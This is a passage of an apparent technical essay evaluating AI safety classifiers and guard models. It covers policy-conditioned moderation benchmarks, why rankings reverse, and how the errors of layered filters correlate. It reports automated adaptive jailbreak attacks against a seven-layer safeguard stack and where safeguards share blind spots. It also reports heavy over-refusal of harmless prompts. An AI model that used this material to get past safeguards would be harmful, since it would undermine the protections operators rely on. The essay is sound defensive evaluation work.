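OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. The main test in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a model several policies at once and counts its answer as correct only if it gets the label right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the larger of the two models from which OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%. OpenAI's internal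 Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%.

These scores look worse than they are, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. Still, a company that enforces several policies at once should expect frequent errors on texts as difficult as those in the test.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to check a conversation against whatever rules the user supplies. They started with about 500 handwritten rules, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. Many of the rules have little to do with harm, such as a ban on offering discounts. The test set, DynaBench, contains 543 conversations and none of the training rules. Some of its policies forbid language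 that ordinary safety categories would allow, and others permit what those categories might forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

The largest DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Guard models built around fixed categories scored far lower, with 20.9 for WildGuard and 13.1 for LlamaGuard3. Their developers didn't design them to enforce rules about discounts, so the low scores aren't surprising.

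A more informative experiment trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data. The scores are F1 on WildGuard's safety test set and on DynaBench.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Policy data only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with a larger training set | 74.5 | 71.8 |

In this experiment, training on safety data did little to teach the model to follow new rules. Training on both kinds of data gave good results on both tests, but each score was a few points below that of the specialised version.

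### When the policy changes and the content does not

A high score on a test like DynaBench doesn't prove that a model is using the policy. It may have learned what violations tend to look like, which would let it get many answers right without using the policy. A better test would be to keep the content the same, change the policy so that the correct label changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

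In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that a harmful text broke, which should make the text acceptable. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model correctly switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

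When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the models nearly always answered "safe". So the models' answers depend on whether there is a list of rules, but often not on which rules are on it. One defence of DynaGuard is that a policy without a rule against something differs from one that explicitly permits it, and a cautious model might reasonably fall back on ordinary ideas of harm. But this doesn't explain why the order of the rules matters.

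*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on images, with policies that spell out what is allowed. For example, a medical policy may permit nudity in an educational context, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon, and a program applied each policy's rules to those facts to produce the correct labels.

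The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct labels. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that ignores the policy scores zero. Tossing a coin for every answer would score about 25. The table gives averages over familiar and unfamiliar policies.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
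| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, but it fails on about 97% of the pairs. It evidently detects risky images but gives much the same answer whatever the policy. Even Gemini fails on about half of the pairs. Human annotators labelled 89% of individual cases correctly, so the task isn't impossibly ambiguous.

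PolicyShiftGuard did better largely because Song and colleagues trained it on such pairs. They first trained it on policies whose rules appeared in random order, so that it couldn't rely on their position. They then showed it the same image with a policy that blocks it, $q^+$, and a policy that permits it, $q^-$, and added the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{margin} - [\,s(q^+) - s(q^-)\,]\bigr),$$

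where $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe". The penalty disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2, although the training data were otherwise the same.

The improvement carries over only partly to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had seen in training and 69.9% on other kinds, where Gemini reached 78.3%. The policies were also mostly in English and similar in structure. A company's real policy may be longer and vaguer, and its moderators may follow unwritten conventions.

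*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on moderation at the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, was ineffective without further adaptation, and giving it the full platform policy did not close the performance gap. Even the best method based on past moderation decisions had an F1 score of 0.59. If the written policy does not determine the label, adding it to the input does not fully remove the disagreement between deployments.

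Even an imperfect policy reader can beat a fixed classifier, though. Suppose again that the children's and adult policies disagree on 6% of texts, and that a model handles 72% of these disputed texts correctly under both policies, as PolicyShiftGuard did with its images. The disputed texts add between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points to the sum of the model's error rates under the two policies, depending on how often it gets both answers wrong, compared with 6 points for a fixed classifier. The policy reader loses this advantage if its error rate on the undisputed texts exceeds the fixed classifier's by more than about 1.4 to 2.3 points. A company would need to measure this difference for itself.

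## How classifier rankings change between test sets

Published tests seldom rank the same classifier first. Kramár and colleagues ran one of the most detailed comparisons, with 16 classifiers and nine sets of prompts. Four sets contain harmless prompts, either ordinary traffic or innocent security questions, and five contain requests for help with cyberattacks. Thirteen of the classifiers are probes, and the other three are general-purpose Gemini models prompted to judge the user's text with a yes or no.

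One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. The table compares Flash with two simple probes. The mean linear probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores, while the attention probe learns which tokens should count most. Each figure is the percentage of a test set that the classifier gets wrong, and the last column gives the lowest figure among the 16.

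| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attention probe | Mean linear probe | Lowest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Harmless: short security questions | 14.09 | 10.07 | 11.41 | 4.70 |
| Harmless: ordinary long prompts | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmless: security conversations | 19.67 | 3.28 | 8.20 | 1.64 |
| Harmful: short requests | 8.58 | 9.98 | 13.69 | 8.12 |
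| Harmful: requests in long prompts | 6.06 | 87.88 | 99.13 | 0.0 |
| Harmful: conversations | 13.51 | 35.91 | 63.32 | 2.70 |
| Harmful: known jailbreaks | 8.74 | 2.40 | 70.48 | 0.8 |
| Harmful: new jailbreaks | 20.65 | 43.39 | 47.56 | 3.94 |

Flash isn't the best classifier on any of the nine sets. It comes first overall because it is never very bad, with no error rate above 21%. Its lead also depends on how the sets are weighted. If all nine counted equally, one of the probes would come first with an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.3% for Flash.

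Kramár and colleagues conclude that no single method dominates, which is true of the whole list. But the attention probe has a lower error rate than the mean linear probe on all nine test sets, so choosing between these two would be easy, even though neither is the best available. In each of the other 119 possible pairs, each classifier beats the other on at least one set.

### Sampling noise

The published table has no error bars, and at least one of the test sets seems to be very small. Every false alarm rate for the harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. The lowest rate, 1.64%, would then be one mistake, and the attention probe's 3.28% would be two. That difference is too small to justify choosing one classifier over another, though Flash's 12 mistakes are harder to attribute to chance.

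Rankings also depend on luck in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times, kept the run that did best on separate validation data, and then resampled the runs to estimate how often one type would beat another. The type they selected for further experiments beat the mean linear probe every time, but beat a probe designed by an automated search only 51% of the time. Luck could therefore change the order of the best few designs, though it is unlikely to close the gap between good and bad ones.

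When several classifiers are about equally good, almost certainly none of them will come first on every test set. If there are four classifiers and luck alone decides which comes first on each set, the chance that the same one comes first on all nine sets is $4 \times (1/4)^9$, or one in 65,536.

One classifier can also beat another in every comparison by luck. If a coin toss decided each comparison, this would happen in one pair in 256, so a single sweep among 120 pairs would not be surprising. The attention probe's sweep is convincing mainly because some of the gaps are large. It missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while the mean linear probe missed 70.5%.

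Guard models often have very similar average scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on seven public test sets that they had kept out of its training. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two, much like the likelihood ratio in the previous section. It had the best average rank, but it had the best F1 score on only two of the six sets that mix harmful and harmless items. Its average F1 was 84.91, compared with 84.83 for WildGuard. That difference of 0.08 points is too small for a company to choose between the two on that basis.

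### Thresholds

Two classifiers can also swap places because one flags more readily than the other. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) collected several examples in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They hypothesize that any attempt to let less harm through a filter will necessarily make the system less useful, cause more false alarms or slow it down. Despite the paper's title, this is a different claim from Wolpert's theorem. They tested 22 filters on ten sets of prompts, five for harmless use and five for attacks. All five authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested.

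Microsoft's Azure filter had a perfect F1 score on three of the test sets for harmless use, but scored 0.010 on one of the attack sets. If every prompt in that attack set is harmful, Azure caught about one in 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to reason before deciding, scored 0.986 on the same attacks but 0.857 on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, where Azure's score was perfect.

Two filters can swap first and last place between a set of harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones even if neither can tell the two kinds apart. A filter that never flags anything gets every harmless prompt right and every harmful one wrong, and a filter that flags everything does the opposite. Azure isn't quite this extreme, since it scored 0.773 on a set of long jailbreaks. But its threshold, or the range of harms it checks for, clearly suits harmless traffic much better than attacks.

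The hypothesis is correct for a single filter when only the threshold changes, but not when a company replaces one filter with another. In Kumar and colleagues' own results, Enkrypt's product has a higher F1 score than Guardrails AI's on all ten sets and is also faster. It is reasonable to be sceptical of a company's test of its own product, especially since Enkrypt's scored 1.000 on long jailbreaks compiled by its staff, while the next best filter scored 0.840. Still, these results conflict with the paper's claim that a trade-off is necessary.

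The trade-off between performance and speed is easier to find. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, did at least as well as OpenAI's moderation service on all ten test sets but took roughly one and a half to two times as long. A company with a strict time limit could reasonably prefer OpenAI's service.

Lek and colleagues report F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and also the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the threshold from the quality of the scores. On ToxicChat, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard has an area of 90.5 and LLaDA-Guard has 84.5, but their F1 scores are 69.0 and 77.6. Qwen3Guard is better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its F1 is lower because 0.5 is a poor threshold for it on this set. The threshold formula, or tuning the threshold on some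 of the company's own traffic, could probably correct that. Thresholds don't explain every reversal, though, because five different models still rank first by area on at least one of the six mixed sets.

Changing the wording of a prompt can have the same effect as changing a threshold. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu asked general-purpose models to answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it pass. On a set of moral judgments, Google's Gemma 2 flagged 26% of the harmless items and missed 6% of the harmful ones. When Hu swapped the two letters and changed nothing else, those rates became 4% and 46%. The first version would therefore rank above the second on a test with mostly harmful items, but below it on a test with mostly harmless ones.

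A threshold that works for short texts may also fail for long ones. One of the Gemini probes has the lowest or joint lowest miss rate on four of the five harmful sets, but it flags 44% of ordinary long prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose its threshold using short prompts. The probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over the text, and a long text has more tokens that could score highly by accident.

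A carefully chosen threshold can still suit one group better than another. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers at Anthropic, one for prompts and one for replies, to stop requests about chemical weapons. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on general conversations within set limits. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude, but the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A limit on false alarms in general traffic does little to protect chemistry students, because they send a small share of that traffic and their harmless questions look most like the harmful ones.

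### Conflicting labels

Sometimes the classifiers behave the same way on every test set, but the correct answers differ between sets. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets and ranked them by recall, the share of harmful texts caught. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84%. But on one dataset, StrongREJECT, it caught only 55% of the 154 prompts, while the models ranked second to fifth each caught all of them.

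Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on its third label, "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted that label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. Ranking by recall favours models that flag a lot, and a filter that flagged everything would have ranked first. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard scored slightly higher than Qwen3Guard on F1.

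About 85% of the texts come from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, where an automatic tool had scored each text for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues treated a text as unsafe if its score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. Moving the cut-off changes which answers are correct, but not the texts or the models' answers. The share of unsafe texts in the whole benchmark is 90.6% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 24.5% with 0.7. The table gives the F1 scores of the five models with the highest recall.

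| Model | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 81.9 | 75.6 | 49.4 |
| Nemotron | 75.6 | 76.1 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 73.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| MD-Judge | 71.5 | 72.0 | 54.3 |
| Granite Guardian | 69.2 | 72.6 | 55.3 |

The order at a cut-off of 0.7 is the reverse of the order at 0.3. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true of recall but not of F1. Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off and the lowest precision of the five at the stricter ones. Flagging freely works well when nine in ten texts are unsafe, but badly when only a quarter are. So we can't tell from this benchmark which of the five models is best until somebody decides how toxic a text must be to count as unsafe.

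Rankings also change when the test policies come from different industries. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 guards in 12 areas, including finance, law and social media, using rules from more than 150 policy documents. Four different guards rank first by F1 in at least one area. A guard that uses GPT-4o leads in all three social media areas, for example, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models leads in finance, law and education. Many of the guards have fixed categories of harm that barely cover insider trading or forged court filings, so a low score in those areas may reflect a different policy rather than poor detection.

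Even so, MDJudge 2 and 13 other guards had higher F1 scores than Azure's filter in all 12 areas. This isn't domination in the sense used earlier, because F1 is a poor measure of a filter that rarely flags anything. Azure caught less than 14% of the violations in every area, but a company that cared only about false alarms might still choose it.

A classifier can do badly on one test set and well on another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came 13th of the 14 models in Harsh and colleagues' test, with a recall of 25%. On the Japanese test in Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues' *WildGuardTestJP*, the same model had an F1 score of 87.4 on prompts, close to the best score of 88.5. The most likely reason is that most of the first test consists of text fragments with toxicity scores, while the second consists of requests to a chatbot. The written policy that each team gave the model may also have mattered,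 since gpt-oss-safeguard relies on one.

### Public test prompts

A model can do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same or very similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by adding 145 unpublished prompts to 1,300 public ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%. Its accuracy on the unpublished prompts was 33.8%, and it fell from first to fifth among the nine models Young compares on both sets.

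The two sets also differ in their balance of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects the ranking. The unpublished set has 135 harmful prompts and only ten harmless ones, while the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A filter that flagged everything would be 93% accurate on the unpublished set and beat every model in the study. The two models that did best on that set, with accuracies of 51.0% and 49.7%, also had by far the highest false alarm rates, at about 35%. Their lead may therefore come partly from flagging more prompts of both kinds.

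But Qwen3Guard's own decline is too large for the mix of prompts to explain. Based on the published totals, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful unpublished ones. The margin of error for the small set is about eight percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the decline either.

Young says that the results don't prove that test prompts leaked into the training data. The unpublished prompts may be harder, or Qwen3Guard may have learned the usual style of public prompts without having seen those particular ones. Whichever explanation is right, a model's place on a public leaderboard is weak evidence of how it will perform on attacks its developers haven't seen, so making a private test set is worthwhile for a company choosing a filter.

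### Differences in ability

Some reversals remain after allowing for all of this. Kavumba and colleagues translated WildGuard's English test set into Japanese and kept the original labels. WildGuard, which is close to the top in several English comparisons, had an F1 score of 77.3 on the Japanese prompts, while PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, had 88.5. A different policy is unlikely to explain the gap, since the labels came from WildGuard's own dataset. WildGuard also did worse than PolyGuard on both adversarial and ordinary prompts, so it is probably just worse at Japanese.

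Smaller gaps in this test mean much less. When Kavumba and colleagues had seven people label 200 of the translated items, their prompt labels matched the originals only 79.5% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues also trained two of the guards themselves, which scored 88.5 and 88.2. With labels this noisy, it's impossible to tell whether either is better or worse than PolyGuard.

The Gemini probes provide the clearest evidence of a real weakness, because a change in training removed it. The attention probe missed 88% of harmful requests in long prompts, where a short request can be lost among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A version that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. Its false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from zero to 1.2%, and training cost 22 times as much. The original probe therefore did badly on that set because of its training data,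 not because doing well on short prompts made it unavoidable.

Differences in ability can make rankings stable as well as unstable. Hu compared five general-purpose models on seven public test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Removing any one set left the overall order unchanged. Gemma 2 came first overall, and it had a lower sum of miss rate and false alarm rate than Mistral's model on every set. In Lek and colleagues' results, LLaDA-Guard beats the larger Granite Guardian model on all seven sets. One can safely reject many classifiers, even if none is the undisputed best.

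Hu also found that the choice among the remaining models depends on the base rate of harmful items and the relative seriousness of each kind of error, as the theory predicts. OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful items on average but flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It had the lowest total error rate of six models when at most 5% of items were harmful and both kinds of error were weighted equally.

### Why reversals don't confirm the theorem

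The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible labelling, but these test sets together contain only a tiny number of them, which people or automated tools chose to represent some idea of harm. The results are also for trained classifiers, not the learning algorithms that the theorem is about.

If the uniform average described these tests, every classifier would be wrong about half the time on unseen prompts. Flash's worst error rate on any of the nine Gemini sets is 21%. Even on the 61 harmless conversations, where it did unusually badly, it made only 12 mistakes. Someone guessing by coin toss would make 12 or fewer only about once in a million attempts.

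Rankings can also reverse between test sets even if a single classifier is best on all of them. Suppose one filter misclassifies 4% of schoolchildren's messages and 10% of security researchers' messages, while another misclassifies 10% and 4% respectively. The first does better on the schoolchildren's messages and the second on the researchers', but a third filter with an error rate of 3% for both groups would do better than either of them on both. Even where the ideal rule $h^*$ is best for everyone, two imperfect approximations to it can make errors on different messages, and each will then do better than the other on some test sets.

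The theorem is a mathematical result and holds whatever the benchmarks show. Even if Flash had won on all nine sets, it would have lost under some other labellings of the same prompts. The benchmarks measure how particular filters perform under particular policies. The reversals have different causes, which call for different remedies. A company can fix a bad threshold in an afternoon and fill a gap in the training data with more examples, but if two of its policies give the same text different labels, it has to tell the filter which policy applies.

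## How the errors of several layers combine

The no-free-lunch theorem is no reason for a company to run several filters on every message when it can't find one it trusts for everyone, because a layered filter is itself one classifier. Suppose that, of the two unseen prompts about weapons in the earlier example, one filter flags only A and another flags only B. Blocking whatever either filter flags is the same as using one filter that flags both prompts, and that filter has an average error of one half, the same as each of the original filters.

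A stack of filters can still outperform any single layer on real traffic. Whether it does depends on which messages each layer gets wrong, and especially on how many harmful messages get past all of them.

### Rules for combining two layers

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the miss rates of two layers, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their false alarm rates. Let $m_{12}$ be the share of harmful messages that both layers miss, and $a_{12}$ the share of harmless messages that both flag. The two simplest rules then have these error rates:

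| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either layer flags | $m_{12}$ | $a_1 + a_2 - a_{12}$ |
| Block only if both layers flag | $m_1 + m_2 - m_{12}$ | $a_{12}$ |

If either of two layers can block a message, the stack misses no more harmful messages than the layer with fewer misses, but it raises at least as many false alarms as the layer with more. Requiring both layers to flag a message has the opposite effect. Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking on either flag gives a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1.99%. Requiring both flags gives a miss rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

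The better rule depends on the base rate, as the best threshold did. The next table gives the weighted total of errors per million messages, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Base rate | One layer | Either may block | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,009,000 | about 118,000 | about 1,900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 11,000 | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |

At the low base rate, adding a second layer that can block content on its own nearly doubles the loss from errors, even though it is as good as the first and its errors are independent. With ten such layers, the false alarm rate would be about 9.6%.

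Comparing the stack with one layer at its old threshold also favors the stack. The company could lower that layer's threshold until it flagged 1.99% of harmless messages, as the stack does. If its miss rate then fell to 1%, the extra layer would add no benefit. A stack is worth having only if it catches more harm than a single classifier tuned to the same false alarm rate.

### Cascades with two thresholds

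In a cascade, a cheap classifier gives each message a score $s$. It passes the message if $s$ is below a lower threshold $l$, blocks it if $s$ is above an upper threshold $u$, and otherwise sends it to a costlier classifier, which decides. The error rates are

$$m = P(s<l \mid \text{harmful}) + P(l \le s \le u,\ \text{costlier one passes} \mid \text{harmful}),$$

$$a = P(s>u \mid \text{harmless}) + P(l \le s \le u,\ \text{costlier one flags} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

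Suppose the cheap classifier passes 6% of harmful messages, blocks 54% and refers 40% to the costlier classifier, which misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 6% + 2% = 8%. Replacing the costlier classifier with a perfect one would reduce that only to 6%, because the messages that the cheap classifier passes never reach it. To get below 6%, the company would have to lower $l$ and pay for more referrals. A better costlier classifier also wouldn't help harmless messages that score above $u$, because the cheap classifier blocks them without referring them.

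The 5% miss rate in this example may also be too low. The referred messages are the ones the first classifier could not classify confidently, and they may well be harder than average for the second classifier too. If so, the second classifier's miss rate on a general test set is too low to use in the formula.

### The covariance of misses

When any layer in a stack may block, a company most needs to know $m_{12}$, the fraction of harmful items that both layers miss. It equals the product of the two layers' miss rates only if their misses are statistically independent.

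Let $M_1(x)$ and $M_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two layers miss a harmful message $x$. For a fixed classifier and an exact text, each is 0 or 1. They can lie in between if $x$ stands for a type of message, or if training involves chance. Suppose that, once $x$ is given, an error by one layer has no bearing on an error by the other. The chance that both miss $x$ is then $M_1(x)M_2(x)$, and averaging over harmful traffic gives

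$$m_{12} = E[M_1M_2] = m_1m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(M_1,M_2).$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance, $E[M_1M_2]-E[M_1]E[M_2]$. The covariance is positive if the layers tend to be more likely to fail on the same messages, and negative if each tends to do well on the messages the other handles badly. So layers can fail independently on each message and still fail together far more often than $m_1m_2$.

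In the first three rows of the table below, each layer misses 10% of harmful messages. In the rows with hard messages, each layer is assumed to miss 82% of the messages that are hard for it and 2% of the rest. The last column shows the share of one layer's misses that the other catches.

| Harmful traffic | Each layer misses | Both miss | Caught by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages equally hard | 10% | 1% | 90% |
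| Same tenth hard for both | 10% | 6.8% | 32% |
| A different tenth hard for each | 10% | 0.36% | 96% |
| Same 30% hard for both | 26% | 20% | 22% |

For the second row, the calculation is $0.1 \times 0.82^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0676$. In the third row, a message that is hard for one layer is easy for the other, so both miss it with probability $0.82 \times 0.02$. The covariance is slightly negative, and the stack misses fewer messages than it would if the layers' errors were independent. The layers have the same individual miss rates in all three stacks, so those rates cannot be used to tell the stacks apart.

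The last row shows what happens to the second stack when hard messages grow from 10% to 30% of harmful traffic. Neither layer has become worse at catching either kind of message, but together they now miss 20%, three times as much as before. Multiplying their new miss rates would predict 6.8%. A company should expect this change, because attempts to evade a filter raise the share of hard messages. The third stack is affected much less. If the share that is hard for one layer grows to 30% while the share that is hard for the other stays at 10%, the two layers jointly miss only about 0.7%.

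### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem decades before anyone built a safety classifier. To protect a critical system from programming mistakes, they would have separate teams write the same program and compare the outputs, hoping that the teams' mistakes would differ. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. They imagined drawing each program at random from everything that a population of programmers might write. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of those programs that fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn independently both fail with probability

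$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

This is the covariance formula with $M_1 = M_2 = \theta$. The variance of $\theta$ can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was difficult, which makes it more likely that the other program failed as well.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

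The result applies almost directly to classifiers trained with one recipe from different random starting points, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probes. For a given set of training data, the runs are independent draws from one population. On average, the combined miss rate of two runs is never lower than the product of their separate miss rates, and it is usually higher.

A majority vote can be even less helpful. If three layers vote and each misses a message with probability $\theta$, the majority misses it with probability $3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3$, which is larger than $\theta$ whenever $\theta$ is between one half and one. On messages that each layer misses 82% of the time, the vote misses 91%. If a tenth of harmful messages are this hard for every layer, the vote misses 9.3% of all harmful messages, against 10% for a single layer. If all harmful messages were equally hard and each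 layer still missed 10%, the vote would miss 2.8%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, assume that the two programs come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so in theory the two programs could fail together less often than independent ones. This is a reason to combine different kinds of classifier in a layered filter instead of several copies of one kind. But the improvement isn't guaranteed, because the same inputs may be hard for both methods even when the methods look very different.

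Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran all 27 on the same million random test cases.

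Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. These two failed on the same test 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

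Some of the shared mistakes were very specific. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson found that roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs.

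They said that the result concerned one small problem and did not show that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, majority systems of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some individual programs. Despite this average gain, a system's reliability could not be calculated from that of its parts.

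Unlike radar echoes, some of a chatbot's users try to defeat the software. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that a probabilistic approach is also valid for security. The covariance formula holds for any traffic, but an attacker can change the covariance by changing the traffic.

### A seven-layer stack under attack

Two studies from 2026 measured how far the errors of AI safety layers overlap. Both use the correlation coefficient $\phi$, which rescales the covariance:

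$$\phi = \frac{m_{12} - m_1m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}.$$

The coefficient $\phi$ is 0 for independent layers and 1 for layers that miss exactly the same items. It is 0.64 in the worked example where the same tenth of messages is hard for both layers.

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak safety training. The safeguards were two statistical filters on the prompt, two probes, a guard model, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a component that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. An automated attack that adapted to each safeguard made three separate attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. An attempt succeeded if the safeguard let it through and the model then gave a harmful reply.

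Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, $\phi$ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and colleagues also ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so these correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share blind spots. The attack tended to succeed on the same requests each time, with or without a safeguard.

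Most of the correlation came from how hard each request was. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model complied with a request reduced the average $\phi$ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, the same adjustment removed only 34%. The remaining correlation is therefore not a fixed property of the safeguards, and the experiment can't establish that it comes from similarities in how they work.

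A high $\phi$ can mean that the layers do nothing. When every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts, one of the statistical filters and one of the probes blocked none of them. Their correlation was exactly 1 because the outcome in both cases depended only on Vicuna.

The table gives results for the unprotected model, the guard model alone, and the assembled stacks with and without the guard model. The 100 harmless prompts are harder than everyday traffic because the benchmark's designers matched them to the harmful ones.

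| Safeguards | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The difference between 3% and 2% is well within chance. Adding six layers to the guard model therefore brought no measurable gain in security, and it more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts. If this were the only type of attack, a company with these seven components should deploy the guard model alone. But a second type of automated attack raised the success rate against the guard model from 3% to 19%, and Alotaibi and colleagues did not report how well the full stack resisted it.

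Multiplying the attack success rates for individual layers gives an estimate for the full stack that is far too low. Attacks on the six weaker layers, tested one at a time, succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. The product of those rates is about 14%, but the success rate against the assembled stack was 57%. Part of the problem is that the unprotected model already resists 26% of attacks, and multiplying counts that resistance once per layer. By this method, six layers that did nothing would appear to reduce the success rate to 16%.

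A more careful estimate counts the requests on which all six layers failed when attacked separately. This gives 47%, still below the measured 57%. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, which measurements of single layers can't detect. Luck in the attack probably explains much of the gap too. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, so this method would produce a gap of seven percentage points even with no safeguards. The gaps for the four pairs of layers that Alotaibi and colleagues tested were between seven and nine points.

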